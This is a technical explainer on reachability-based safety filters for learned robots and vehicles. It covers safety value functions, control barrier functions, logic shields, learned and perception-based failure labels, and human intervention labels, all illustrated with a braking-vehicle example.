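# Where the Unsafe Set Comes From in Reachability-Based Safety for Learned Agents

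## Failure sets, unsafe sets and safety filters

Reachability-based safety is a family of methods for keeping an autonomous system, such as a car, a drone or a robot arm, out of situations that end in failure. An engineer first describes the failure, such as a collision, a fall or a spill. A computation then works backwards from that description to find every situation in which the failure has become unavoidable. While the system runs, a safety filter between the agent and its motors replaces any action that would lead into one of those situations.

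The methods come from control engineering, where the engineer often knows the equations of motion and can define failure by an explicit boundary. Both assumptions hold less reliably for agents that learn from data. For example, a household robot may have to avoid spilling a bag of sweets, but nobody has a formula for when the bag counts as spilled. The description of failure must instead come from people who label examples, a classifier trained on their labels, or demonstrations in which nothing went wrong. The mathematics applied to that description is the same as before, and its guarantee covers failure as described, even if the description doesn't match actual spills.

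### A vehicle and a wall

A *state* s is the list of numbers that describes the system at one moment. For a vehicle driving straight at a wall, the distance d to the wall and the speed v are enough. An *action* a is something the agent can choose to do at that moment. The *dynamics* f give the next state, f(s,a). A *policy* is any rule that picks an action in each state, whether it is a neural network, a few lines of code or a person with a joystick.

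The letter a is also the usual symbol for acceleration, so in the wall example only, it stands for the vehicle's maximum braking, 5 m/s². The action in that example is the applied braking b, which ranges from 0 to a.

The *failure set* contains the states in which the failure has already happened, here every state with d at or below 0. A *margin function* l(s) turns the set into a number: it is negative exactly on the failure set, and elsewhere it usually measures how far away failure is. Here l(s) = d does the job. (At d = 0 the bumper touches the wall and the margin is zero. Authors assign that edge to either side, and nothing below depends on it.)

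*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) uses the example of a vehicle braking before a wall to show why distance alone does not determine whether the vehicle is safe. Braking from speed v at the maximum deceleration a takes v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2, so the vehicle covers v²/(2a) before it stops. At 10 m/s with a deceleration of 5 m/s², it needs two seconds and 10 m to stop. If it is 8 m from the wall at that speed, all its distance sensors still show free space, but it will hit the wall at about 4.5 m/s even with the brakes fully on.

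That state belongs to the *unsafe set*, the states from which no policy can avoid failure. For the vehicle, it is the region where d is below v²/(2a). The unsafe set contains the failure set and usually many more states, depending on the dynamics. At 20 m/s the vehicle needs 40 m to stop, while at a standstill the two sets have the same boundary. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) treats the difference between the two sets as the fundamental problem of safety-critical control, because an action that breaks no rule now can make a later catastrophe inevitable.

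The *safe set* contains every state outside the unsafe set. From each safe state, some action leads to another safe state, so there is a policy that keeps the agent in the safe set forever.

### The safety value function

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, named after the differential equation behind its continuous-time version, computes the unsafe set from a *safety value function*. This function, V(s), is the smallest margin the system will meet from state s onwards if it acts optimally to avoid failure. For the vehicle approaching the wall, V = d − v²/(2a). At 12 m and 10 m/s the value is 2, because the vehicle can stop with 2 m to spare. At 8 m and the same speed it is −2, because the vehicle would need another 2 m to stop. The unsafe set is the set of states where V is negative.

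For most systems nobody can write V down directly. It does satisfy an equation that a computer can solve, the *safety Bellman equation*:

V(s) = min{ l(s), max over a of V(f(s,a)) }

The value of a state is the smaller of its current margin and the value of the next state after the best available action. We solve this equation by starting with the guess V = l and repeatedly applying the right-hand side to every state. For the vehicle at 8 m and 10 m/s, with one decision per second, the first guess is 8, its current distance from the wall. After one sweep the value is 0.5, because a second of full braking leaves the vehicle half a metre from the wall and still moving at 5 m/s. After the second sweep the value is −2, where it remains. At 12 m and the same speed, the initial guess is 12, and the two sweeps give 4.5 and then 2.

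The failure set enters this computation only through the function l. This function supplies the first guess and caps the value of every state in every sweep, but no step checks whether l is right.

Sweeping over all states takes a lot of computation. In *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) solve the problem for a small car on a race track. The car's state has five numbers, and their grid has about 159 million points. They put the practical limit at about six numbers. Larger systems need approximations, and one common choice is reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns the values from observed transitions without a formula for f.

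The plain equation is a poor target for such learning, because it has false solutions. Set V to −100 everywhere, in a world where no margin falls below −100. The smaller of l(s) and −100 is always −100, so the equation holds, and it declares every state unsafe. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, introduced a time-discounted form that removes the problem:

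V(s) = (1 − γ) l(s) + γ min{ l(s), max over a of V(f(s,a)) }

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that can be read as the probability that the episode continues for another step. When γ is below 1, the right-hand side is a contraction, meaning that each application brings any two guesses closer together. The equation therefore has exactly one solution, and repeated updates approach it, at least when the values are stored in a table rather than a neural network.

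Discounting mixes the present margin into the value through the equation's first term, so a state with plenty of room around it can get a positive value even when failure is unavoidable. A vehicle 9.5 m from the wall at 10 m/s cannot stop in time, and its true value is −0.5. With one decision per second and γ = 0.9, the discounted equation gives about +0.7. With γ = 0.99 it gives about −0.4, which has the correct sign. The solution approaches the true V as γ approaches 1, so practitioners raise γ during training. *λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) raises it from 0.9 to 0.99 in the discounted baseline for its experiments on humanoid robots. The effect of a given γ also depends on the step length. At fifty decisions per second, γ = 0.99 corresponds to an expected look-ahead of only two seconds.

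*Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues, 2026) discounts differently, multiplying each future margin by a positive factor that shrinks with time. Because a positive factor cannot change a margin's sign, this discounting does not move the boundary of the computed set. The paper also proves that the matching Bellman operator is still a contraction.

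Once V has been computed, the filter can use it to check each action the agent proposes. It computes the next state and executes the action if V is zero or more there. Otherwise it executes the action whose next state has the highest V. Suppose the vehicle travels at 10 m/s, makes ten decisions a second, and has a policy that never brakes. At 11 m from the wall, the filter allows the vehicle to coast, since the next state is at 10 m, where V is zero. At 10 m, coasting would lead to a value of −1, so the filter applies the full brakes and the vehicle stops with its bumper at the wall. Wang and colleagues point out that this switching filter is the least restrictive in principle, but it can produce jerky motion when the policy keeps proposing actions that lead towards the boundary.

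### Control barrier functions

A *control barrier function* h is a smooth function that passes a local test but, unlike V, need not solve an optimisation problem. In every state with h(s) ≥ 0, some allowed action must satisfy dh/dt ≥ −α(h(s)), where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, such as α(h) = h. Well inside the region, h may fall quickly. At the edge, where h = 0, it must not fall at all, so the system cannot leave. At each moment, the filter solves a small optimisation problem to find the allowed action closest to the agent's proposal that satisfies the inequality. The failure set constrains the choice of h, because the region h ≥ 0 must contain no failure state. The inequality involves only h and the dynamics, so a filter can satisfy it even if the region is wrong.

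The obvious candidate for the vehicle, the distance h = d, fails the test, although its region contains no collision and so meets the requirement on the failure set. The rate of change of d is −v, which does not depend on the braking b, because brakes change the speed first and the distance only afterwards. If the vehicle reaches the wall, where d = 0, with any speed left, no action can stop h from falling.

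The standard fix is a high-order barrier function, which also limits how fast h may approach zero. In the simplest version, the vehicle must keep its speed in metres per second no higher than its distance from the wall in metres. This would be enough if braking were unlimited, but the rule admits a vehicle 20 m from the wall at 20 m/s, which would have to brake at 20 m/s² to keep obeying it when only 5 m/s² is available. On their race track, Wang and colleagues found that the region from their high-order barrier also included many states outside the true safe set, because the construction ignores the limits on the controls.

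Let h = d − v²/(2a). Its rate of change is −v(1 − b/a), which is zero under full braking, b = a. Since −α(h) is at most zero when h ≥ 0, the test holds everywhere in the region. The region also excludes every collision, since d is at least v²/(2a) there. With α(h) = h, the filter requires braking of at least a(1 − h/v). At 10 m/s, this means no braking at 20 m from the wall, half braking at 15 m and full braking at 10 m. The switching filter would not intervene until 10 m.

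This h is the safety value function of the example. Derajić shows that a safety value function V passes the barrier test at every state of the safe set where it has a gradient. In general V has corners where the gradient does not exist, so he treats it only as a candidate barrier function.

### Shields

A *shield* is a safety filter for a system with finitely many states and a rule written in logic. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) builds one from a safety rule and a coarse finite model of the environment. The rule is written in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must always or never happen. Together, the rule and the model define a game in which the environment picks the next observation and the agent picks the next action. The agent loses if the play ever reaches a forbidden state. Solving the game yields the winning region,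 the states from which the agent can guarantee that it never loses, and the shield blocks every action that might leave this region. In the paper's example, a tank holds 100 litres, an open valve lets in up to 2 litres a second, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. The rule and a labelling function together define the failure set, and the game takes both as given. The labelling function maps each state to the facts that the rule mentions, such as whether the level is above 99 litres.

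### Names in the literature

Papers use different names for these sets, and "unsafe set" is the most confusing term. El-Hajj and colleagues use it for the failure set, which the system must not enter. Other papers, including some that run the computation inside a learned model of the world, use it for the larger set where V is negative. For the vehicle at 10 m/s, the boundaries of the two sets are 10 m apart. A guarantee that a system "never enters the unsafe set" could therefore mean that it does not crash, or that it can always still avoid a crash.

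The term "safe set" has the same problem. Chen and colleagues use it for all states that have not yet failed, so their safe set includes the vehicle 8 m from the wall. Wang and colleagues use it for any failure-free region in which the system can remain, and they call the largest such region the maximal safe set. Symbols also vary between papers. *CrossSafe* (2026), which covers safety filters that transfer between robots, uses h for the margin function, whereas most papers use h for a barrier.

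| Source | States where failure has happened | States where failure is unavoidable | Sign of a bad value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | failure set | outside the maximal safe set | negative |
| Derajić | failure set | backward reachable tube | negative |
| El-Hajj and colleagues | target set, or unsafe set when the task is to avoid it | backward reachable tube | negative |
| Chen and colleagues | outside the safe set | no separate name | positive |
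| Alshiekh and colleagues | unsafe states | outside the winning region | no value function |

Chen and colleagues compute the value of a fixed policy, whereas the definition above assumes the best possible effort. A negative value (positive in their sign convention) therefore means that this policy will fail, although a better one might not. If the vehicle's policy never brakes harder than 2.5 m/s², it needs at least 20 m to stop from 10 m/s, so every state closer than that at this speed counts as unsafe. The resulting set is conservative, and retraining the policy changes it.

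### What may be learned

A person wrote every part of the wall example, but in a learned agent any part may come from data. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) defines the general problem by its dynamics, task objective and safety constraints, each of which may be unknown at the start. It assumes that the robot can measure its own state, perhaps with noise, and does not cover perception. For a safety filter, four parts matter.

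Learned policies are the easiest case for safety filters, which exist largely because of them. The filter checks the proposed action, regardless of how the policy chose it.

Learned dynamics affect the filter itself. If the model was trained on dry roads and the road is wet, so that the true maximum braking is 2.5 m/s², the stopping distance at 10 m/s is 20 m and the filter will brake 10 m too late. Learned perception can give the filter the wrong input. If a network reads the distance as 12 m when it is 8 m, the filter receives a safe state when the true state is unsafe. Both errors can at least be measured. The vehicle can compare the predicted next state with the one it reaches, and an engineer can check the distance with a tape measure.

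The following sections cover the learned failure set, which is harder to check. An instrument can record whether the vehicle touched the wall, but whether a robot handled a patient roughly or left a kitchen in a dangerous state is a judgement, and the labelers' opinions may be the only reference for l. An agent with a perfect model and perfect sensors will still steer around whatever set it has, even if that set leaves out half of the failures.

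## Writing the failure set by hand

If the system already measures the quantities that define a failure, an engineer can write the failure set directly. The engineer writes it as a margin function for reachability, a region to stay in for a barrier function, or a logical rule for a shield. A formula covers every state, including those the agent has never visited, and other engineers can check it line by line. Problems arise when a learned detector has to supply the formula's inputs.

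### Signed distances

The usual margin function for reachability is a *signed distance*, which is the distance to the edge of the failure set, made negative inside it. For a robot at position p and a round pillar with centre c and radius r, it is l(s) = |p − c| − r. A robot 3 m from the centre of a pillar of radius 2 m has a margin of 1 m. Any other function with the same sign would give the same unsafe set, but a signed distance changes gradually, by at most one metre for each metre the robot moves. A function that jumps from +1 to −1 at the pillar's surface would give a barrier filter no slope to use.

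Engineers combine conditions with minima and maxima. If either of two conditions counts as failure, the margin is min(l₁, l₂), which is negative as soon as one of them is. If failure requires both at once, the margin is max(l₁, l₂). Suppose the vehicle from the wall example may touch the wall at up to 0.5 m/s, as it would when docking, but may never exceed 15 m/s. Then

l(s) = min{ max(d, 0.5 − v), 15 − v }

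The inner maximum is negative only if the vehicle has reached the wall and is still moving faster than 0.5 m/s. The formula compares metres with metres per second, which doesn't change the sign but does affect the discounted Bellman equation, because that equation mixes the present margin into the value. It therefore helps to scale the terms so that a margin of 1 is about equally urgent in each.

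The conditions must go into one margin function before anyone computes V. Suppose the vehicle is 12 m from the wall at 10 m/s, and a lorry 5 m behind it, at the same speed, has just started to brake. The vehicle can stop in 10 m, so the wall alone gives V = 2. The lorry alone gives V = 5, because without the wall the vehicle could keep driving. But the lorry brakes at only 2.5 m/s² and needs 20 m to stop, so it will end up 15 m ahead of where the vehicle's rear bumper is now, and the vehicle has only 12 m to move into. The vehicle's best option is to move 13.5 m, which violates both conditions by 1.5 m. The true value is therefore −1.5, but taking the smaller of the two separate values would give 2.

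### Enlarging the obstacles

The formula for the pillar may be exact, but the robot's position is an estimate. The standard remedy is to enlarge the obstacle by the largest error the estimate is likely to have. Jahanshahi and Chen (2026), in *Control Barrier-Value Functions under Partial Observability*, derive that error from data. Their simulated robot moves in a plane among round obstacles of radius 2. It receives position readings that are off by up to 0.1 in each direction and must infer its velocity.

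They ran 500 simulations in which they knew the true state, and recorded the largest estimation error in each run. The 476th smallest of these errors was 0.0742. Conformal calibration, which sets a threshold from held-out examples, guarantees with at least 95% probability that a new run of the same kind stays within that error at every sampling time. The new margin of an estimated state is the smallest margin of any state within 0.0742 of it. For a signed distance, this means subtracting 0.0742, so the obstacle's radius grows from 2 to about 2.07. They prove that a robot whose safety filter uses the enlarged obstacles stays clear of the real ones for the whole five-second horizon with at least 95% probability.

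The proof requires valid bounds on how the estimation error grows between samples and how it disturbs the estimator. It also requires future runs to resemble the calibration runs, with the same controller, filter and noise. This second requirement is slightly circular, since the radius changes the filter and the filter can change the runs, so Jahanshahi and Chen repeat the calibration until the radius settles. Enlarging obstacles also reduces free space. Two obstacles a metre apart leave no passage once each has grown by half a metre. Enlargement only helps when an obstacle is mapped in the wrong place, because an obstacle missing from the map has no radius to enlarge.

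### Choosing a region that the controls can keep

The designer of a barrier function h has to choose two regions. The allowed region contains every state that is not a failure, and the region h ≥ 0 is a part of it where the controls can keep the system. A calculation with the dynamics and the control limits can show that a choice of h is bad, but no calculation can show that the allowed region is wrong, because it depends on what somebody counts as failure.

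Finding a suitable h by hand is hard for most systems, but reachability can supply one. Jahanshahi and Chen build on an earlier construction, the *control barrier-value function* B. B is the smallest value, over the horizon, of e^(cτ) times the margin the system will have τ seconds from now, under the best control and the worst disturbance, where c ≥ 0 is a constant. Because e^(cτ) is positive, it doesn't change the margin's sign, so B defines the same safe set as V.

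The factor also makes B satisfy the barrier condition. After a short time δ, τ is measured from the new time, so the factor on every margin still ahead has been divided by e^(cδ). Under the best control, B is therefore at least e^(−cδ) times its old value. As δ goes to zero, this becomes dB/dt ≥ −cB, the barrier inequality with α(h) = ch. The designer then writes only l, and the computation returns a function that the filter can enforce at each moment. However, the computation needs a grid, which in practice limits it to about six state variables.

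Outside the region, the filter's optimisation problem may have no solution. A common fix is to add a slack variable, which lets the filter violate the inequality at a penalty. As Jahanshahi and Chen point out, the guarantee no longer holds once the slack is positive, so anyone evaluating a deployed filter should check how often that happens.

### Turning a rule into a shield

Some failures depend on what happened earlier. In one of the grid worlds of Alshiekh and colleagues, a robot may stand on a bomb for two steps but not for three, and its position alone cannot show whether it has failed. Temporal logic can express such rules with operators such as G for "at every step" and X for "at the next step". The rule for their water tank requires G(level > 0) and G(level < 100), and for the valve

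G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))

In words, if the valve is open at one step and closed at the next, it must stay closed for two more steps. A second formula applies the same rule with open and closed swapped.

The first step of the construction turns the rule into a *safety automaton*, a finite machine that reads one label and one action per step. For the tank there are three labels (level below 1, from 1 to 99, above 99) and two actions (open, close). The automaton's state stores the history needed to check the rule, such as how long the valve has kept its setting, and the automaton moves to an error state when the agent breaks the rule. When the automaton's state is added to the physical state, the failure set is again an ordinary set, containing every combined state in which the automaton is in its error state.

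A second automaton, the *abstraction*, describes how the labels can change. An open valve adds 1 to 2 litres a second, and 0 to 1 litre flows out. The abstraction must include everything the real tank can do, but it needs no probabilities. Running the two automata side by side gives a game with 602 states, in which the environment may pick only labels that the abstraction allows.

To solve the game, the algorithm first deletes the error state. It then deletes every state where the environment can choose a label for which all of the agent's actions lead to deleted states, and repeats this step until nothing changes. This is the same backward sweep as in the safety Bellman equation, with "lost" and "not lost" in place of numbers. The remaining states form the winning region, and the shield permits every action that is sure to keep the game inside it.

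This is why the tank's limit is 93 litres. Three seconds of full inflow with no outflow add 6 litres, so a level of 93 rises to 99, which the rule still allows, while a level of 94 rises to 100, which breaks it. At the low end, if the valve closes at 4 litres, the tank can lose 3 litres before the valve may open again, which leaves 1. The shield therefore keeps an open valve open until the level reaches 4.

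The shield can sit before the agent and give it the list of permitted actions, or sit after it and replace any forbidden action. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that no agent can break the rule in either position and that, given the abstraction, the shield blocks no action it could have allowed. The proof holds only while the environment behaves as the abstraction describes. If the real valve let in 3 litres a second, the play would leave the model. The construction counts every such play as won by the agent, so the shield would then permit every action.

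### When a detector supplies the labels

In those experiments the labels were always right. One shield kept a simulated car away from walls. Its input was the side on which a wall was less than 60 pixels away, computed from the car's true position. In the Atari game Seaquest, the agent learned only from the screen image, but its shield got the submarine's depth, oxygen and number of rescued divers directly from the simulator.

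A robot on a street has no simulator to supply the labels, so a neural network has to serve as the labelling function. "A pedestrian is ahead" then means that the network has detected one. The rule "never accelerate while a pedestrian is ahead" is as exact as before, but if the network misses a pedestrian, the shield will let the robot accelerate. The proof that the shield is correct still holds, because it concerns only the labels.

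Small error rates add up over many steps. Suppose a hazard is in view for 1,000 steps, which is less than two minutes at ten decisions a second, and the detector misses it in one step out of 1,000 on average. If the misses are independent, the chance of at least one miss is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

In practice the misses are not independent, because consecutive frames are almost the same picture. A dark coat in front of a dark hedge is still there a tenth of a second later, and the same network will probably make the same mistake. If the misses come in runs of 20 frames at the same average rate, the chance of any miss in 1,000 steps falls to about 5%, but each run is much more dangerous than a single miss. A vehicle at 10 m/s travels only 1 m during one missed frame, and a slightly enlarged failure set can allow for that. During a run of 20 frames it travels 20 m, twice its stopping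 distance. An engineer who assumes independence and multiplies error rates will put the chance of even three misses in a row at one in a billion, and so will dismiss the case that causes the crash. Jahanshahi and Chen allow for this kind of dependence by scoring each run as a single example, by its worst error.

### Shields that allow for wrong labels

One response is to avoid relying on any single reading. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) computes a shield for an agent that cannot observe its state directly. The shield keeps a list of all the states the agent might be in. After each action, it replaces the list with every state the action could have led to, then removes those that could not have produced the new observation. It permits an action only if the agent can still win from every list that could result.

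This needs no probabilities, only a model of which transitions are possible. For a rule that only forbids states, the model may contain transitions that never happen, but it must include every transition that does. It must also include every observation that each state can produce, which is a problem with a learned detector. If the model omits the possibility that the detector misses a pedestrian, a single miss removes the true state from the set of possible states. If the model includes it, no reading can rule out a pedestrian, and the shield may have to treat every street as occupied.

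Probabilities offer a way between the two. Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, feed the detector's confidence into the rule instead of rounding it to yes or no. In their example the detector gives an obstacle ahead a probability of 0.8, and accelerating towards an obstacle causes a crash with probability 0.9. Accelerating is then safe with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28. The shield multiplies the policy's probability for each action by that action's safety and divides by the average safety of the policy's choices:

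π⁺(a|s) = π(a|s) · P(safe|s,a) / P(safe|s)

Actions safer than average become more likely, and the rest become less likely. A conventional shield would round a 0.8 probability of an obstacle up to 1 and forbid acceleration, but it would also round a probability of 0.4 down to 0 and treat the road as empty.

Yang and colleagues tested this in two grid games and a car-racing game, with detectors that were more than 99% accurate. During training, their agent broke the rules 51.3% less often than an agent without a shield and 24.5% less often than one with a conventional shield. These figures only weakly support their conclusion that rounding harms safety even at this accuracy. With perfect sensors, the advantage over the conventional shield was about the same, at 25.7%, so noisy readings can't account for most of it.

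The racing game points to another cause. The conventional shield led to 18% more violations there than no shield, even with perfect sensors. Every label was correct, but the labels recorded where the grass was and not how fast the car was going, so the rule did not account for a fast car sliding onto grass that was still some way off. This is the same mistake as using distance alone as a barrier function for the wall.

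A longer horizon reduces violations but greatly increases computation time. In the grid game Pacman, extending the shield's horizon from one step to two reduced the normalised violation count from 0.82 to 0.65, and a three-step horizon reduced it to 0.57. With four steps, one evaluation of the compiled rule took 27 seconds. The method guarantees only that the shielded policy is at least as safe as the original one, by the shield's own estimate of safety, so violations can still occur.

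In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) have the perception network output a set of possible states. They calibrate the set's size on held-out images so that it contains the true state with a chosen probability, and the shield permits only actions that are acceptable in every state in the set. They test this on a small simulated robot standing in for an aircraft that must follow the centre line of a taxiway. The 15 states combine five bands of sideways offset with three of heading, and failure means leaving the taxiway or turning too far.

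When the sets contained the true state 95% of the time, the agent completed more runs than with a shield that trusted the network's best guess. At 99% and 99.5%, the sets were so large that often no action was acceptable in every state they contained. The agent then got stuck, and it completed fewer runs than with the best-guess shield. It also crashed less, but partly because a stuck agent cannot crash, so a low crash rate for such a shield means little unless we also know how often the agent gets stuck.

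The formal guarantee is weaker than the design suggests. Scarbro and colleagues prove a bound only for an agent that has perfect perception and never gets stuck. If each permitted action carries a risk of at most λ, the chance of failure within n steps is at most 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ. For the strictest setting they tested, λ = 0.1, and their longest run, 30 steps, the bound is 96%. They leave guarantees under imperfect perception to future work, even for a single action. Calibration requires new images to come from the same distribution as the calibration images, but the shield changes which states the agent visits and so may change that distribution.

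Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, avoid that problem by estimating the detector's errors separately for each true state. Suppose a detector misses 2% of pedestrians at night and 0.1% by day. A new controller that drives more at night raises the overall miss rate but leaves both of these rates unchanged. The method computes a confidence interval for each state's miss rate from labelled examples. These intervals can be wide. A detector with no misses in 1,000 independent examples of one state could still, at 95% confidence, miss about 1 in 270.

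At run time the shield keeps a range of probabilities for each state and permits an action only if it is acceptable with at least a chosen probability across the whole range. The numbers of their worked example fit a road that is either clear or blocked. At first the probability that the road is clear lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The detector reports "clear" with probability 0.7 to 0.9 if the road is clear and 0.2 to 0.4 if it is blocked. After one such report, the lowest possible probability of a clear road is

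0.4 × 0.7 / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 0.54

and the highest is about 0.87. If driving on is acceptable only on a clear road, a shield with a threshold of 0.6 will still forbid it.

The guarantee assumes that the dynamics are known and that error rates stay within their intervals after deployment. Fog that was absent from the labelled data can push the rates outside those intervals. The model also assumes that each reading depends only on the current state, so it would treat twenty misses in a row from one patch of glare as independent errors unless the designer makes glare part of the state. The version with a guarantee was also too slow for the largest of the four test problems.

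### Learned transition probabilities

The shields above rely on a model of the environment that somebody has supplied. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, learn its transition probabilities from samples, again as intervals. For each state, the method computes an upper bound β(s) on the probability that the agent will break the rule even if it plays as well as possible:

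β(s) = min over a of [ max over the allowed probabilities of the expected β(s′) ]

Here s′ is the next state, and β is 1 wherever the agent has already broken the rule. The equation has the same structure as the safety Bellman equation and also takes the failure set as a fixed input. The shield starts with a budget equal to the permitted probability of failure. At each step, the agent may take an action only if the budget it will need afterwards, averaged using the worst allowed probabilities, is no larger than the remaining budget.

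The experiments covered two variants of each of three simulated tasks, with between 10 and 20,000 samples per state-action pair and an overall confidence of 95%. Shields built from single best estimates often missed the required level of safety when the number of samples was small or moderate. The interval shields met it throughout, although in one task the smallest sample sizes left the intervals so wide that no shield could satisfy the requirement. Each evaluation had only 15 episodes, too few to measure rare failures, so the main support for the method is its proof.

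That proof assumes that the labelling function is correct and that a finite model captures everything relevant to safety. It also assumes that the engineer knows either which transitions are possible or the smallest probability that any possible transition can have, because no number of samples can show that a transition never happens. The experiments also used a simulator that can sample every action in every state.

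Allowing some probability of failure causes a problem even when the model is fully known. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that, for any threshold strictly between 0 and 1, there are environments in which no shield can guarantee safety without interfering with some safe policy. For example, a coin toss might send the agent left or right, with a safe and a fatal action on each side and a threshold of 50%. A policy that takes the fatal action on only one side meets the threshold. A shield that permits both fatal actions also permits the policy that always dies, but blocking either one interferes with a safe policy. The shield observes only the side the agent was sent to, while whether the fatal action is acceptable there depends on what the agent would have done on the other side.

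The budget of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues avoids this problem because the agent must declare in advance how it will divide its remaining risk among the possible next states. It could assign all of the risk to the left, and the shield would then allow only the safe action on the right.

Many existing probabilistic shields use a simpler local test and block an action only if it raises the risk by more than a set factor. Heck and colleagues show that this test does not guarantee any limit on the total risk. In one of their examples, such a shield permits two successive actions that together bring the chance of failure to 27%, where the specification allowed 10%.

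### Failures that resist a formula

A written failure set guarantees that the filter protects against exactly what the formula describes, in both familiar and unfamiliar states. If the formula is wrong, an engineer can find the faulty term and correct it, in some systems while the agent is running. This approach works only if the failure can be stated in quantities that the robot can obtain.

A rigid object at rest on a flat floor tips over when its centre of mass is no longer above its base, and a margin function for that takes one line. But a robot that pulls a box from the middle of a stack can't evaluate such a function directly, because it can't measure the masses of the other boxes, where their weight sits or how much friction there is between them from a camera image.

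A spill can be clearly defined as a sweet leaving the bag, but a margin function for it would need the position of every sweet, including those hidden beneath the others, and that state isn't available. Nobody can write the same condition as a formula over pixels, so methods that prevent spills from images train a classifier instead.

Social harm lacks a definition to compute from. An engineer could limit how much force a care robot may use when touching a patient, but a painful tug on a sore arm might stay below the limit and be missed, while a firm grip that stops a fall might exceed it and raise a false alarm. Moving the limit trades one error for the other, because whether handling is rough depends on the patient, what they agreed to and how they feel that day, rather than on force. Two nurses watching the same scene may disagree about it. Before anyone can compute an unsafe set for such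 a failure, people have to judge which examples count.

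## Collecting labels of failure from people

People can often recognise a failure that they can't define. An engineer can show them recordings of the agent, or let them watch it live, and use their answers in place of a formula. The set of states these answers identify depends on the question asked, and an engineer who mistakes one set for another will build a filter that acts too late or too early.

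### What to ask

An annotator can go through a recording and label each frame as failed or not. These labels mark the failure set. If the vehicle from the wall example coasts towards the wall at 10 m/s, the annotator labels no frame as failed until the vehicle touches the wall, and the reachability computation adds the 10 m of stopping distance.

Asking people only how each run ended takes less work. If the vehicle parked short of the wall, every state in the run belongs to the safe set, because the actions it took avoided failure. A failed run is less informative. A vehicle that coasts into the wall from 50 m away is in the safe set for the first 40 m. If an engineer labels the whole run as failed, those 40 m become false alarms.

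A person watching live can stop the agent when it looks dangerous. Someone who knew the brakes perfectly and reacted instantly would stop the vehicle at 10 m, so stop signals mark something close to the unsafe set. A person with a veto sees each proposed action and allows or blocks it. At 10 m they would block coasting but allow full braking, so a veto labels a state-action pair.

An engineer who uses stop signals as the failure set may count the stopping distance twice. If the stops mark the unsafe set exactly, the computation adds no distance, because a vehicle outside that set can always stay outside it. But if a cautious supervisor stops any vehicle still moving within 15 m of the wall, the computation adds another 10 m for a vehicle at 10 m/s, which must then start braking 25 m from the wall. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026)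 describes the same effect in policies that learn to avoid stops, which must also give up actions that don't trigger a stop themselves but lead to states where one is unavoidable.

A supervisor's stops provide little information about the task. In one of their simulations, a programmed supervisor stopped a lunar lander when it descended too fast near the ground. A policy trained only to avoid stops learned to stay away from the ground. This limitation matters less for a safety filter, which leaves the task to the policy.

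### Reaction time and foresight

Real supervisors press the button late. If a supervisor recognises the danger exactly 10 m from the wall and takes a second to react, the vehicle covers those 10 m and the mark lands at the wall. The delay moves the label from the edge of the unsafe set to the edge of the failure set. In general, a delay of t seconds puts the mark v²/(2a) − vt from the wall. At 20 m/s, a one-second delay moves it from 40 m to 20 m. Below 10 m/s, with the same delay, the vehicle hits the wall before the supervisor presses the button.

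A reaction time of about a second is realistic. *Autonomous Vehicles*, a study of self-driving test cars in California, gives mean reaction times of 0.83 seconds for Google's test drivers and 0.84 seconds for Mercedes-Benz's. These times were measured from the moment the car alerted the driver, so they exclude the time needed to notice the problem. *Robot Learning on the Job* (2022) reports that an operator who had to notice a robot arm's mistakes unaided needed an average of two seconds to react, during which the robot took about 15 actions. The paper's method labels the actions just before each intervention as a separate class, so that they don't count as ordinary robot behaviour.

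Shifting every label by the average delay doesn't remove the error, because reaction times vary so much. The standard deviation for the Mercedes-Benz drivers was 0.90 seconds, in which a car moving at 10 m/s travels 9 m. People can also react early. In *Modeling Human Response to Robot Errors for Timely Error Detection* (2022), the facial reactions of five participants began on average 0.02 seconds before the coded start of the robot's error, with a standard deviation of 2.21 seconds. Shifting labels by that average would barely change them and would leave the variation uncorrected.

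Supervisors also vary in how closely they pay attention. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) models a supervisor who steps in once the robot's accumulated error passes a threshold. The threshold is low for a focused person and high for a distracted one, who may respond only to critical errors or miss them completely. The fact that a supervisor didn't step in is therefore weak evidence that a state was safe.

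Foresight usually shifts the mark the other way. In *Modeling Supervisor Safe Sets for Improving Collaboration in Human-Robot Teams*, McPherson, Scobee and colleagues (2018) assume that a supervisor has a private and possibly wrong idea of how the robot moves, acts as if computing a safety value function from that idea, and intervenes when the value falls to some level. To recover the idea from data, they computed a library of value functions for a simulated car, each assuming a different limit on how sharply the car can turn. They then chose the function whose values varied least across the points where the person intervened.

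McPherson and colleagues had participants drive the car for a minute, then watch it head for obstacles and decide when to intervene. Of 440 interventions, 397 came while the car could still have turned away, and the other 43 came too late. The researchers excluded anyone whose fitted set did not contain the true unsafe set, so the results may overstate how cautious people are. The fitted sets also differed between participants. Some wanted the car to turn about as late as the true dynamics allowed, while others preferred a wide, early arc.

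When the cars kept to each person's fitted set, needless interventions fell from 12.5 to 7.3 per trial. Doubling the size of every obstacle for everyone reduced them to 4.7, but the difference between 4.7 and 7.3 was not statistically significant. The experiment supports the model of the supervisor better than it supports fitting a set to each person.

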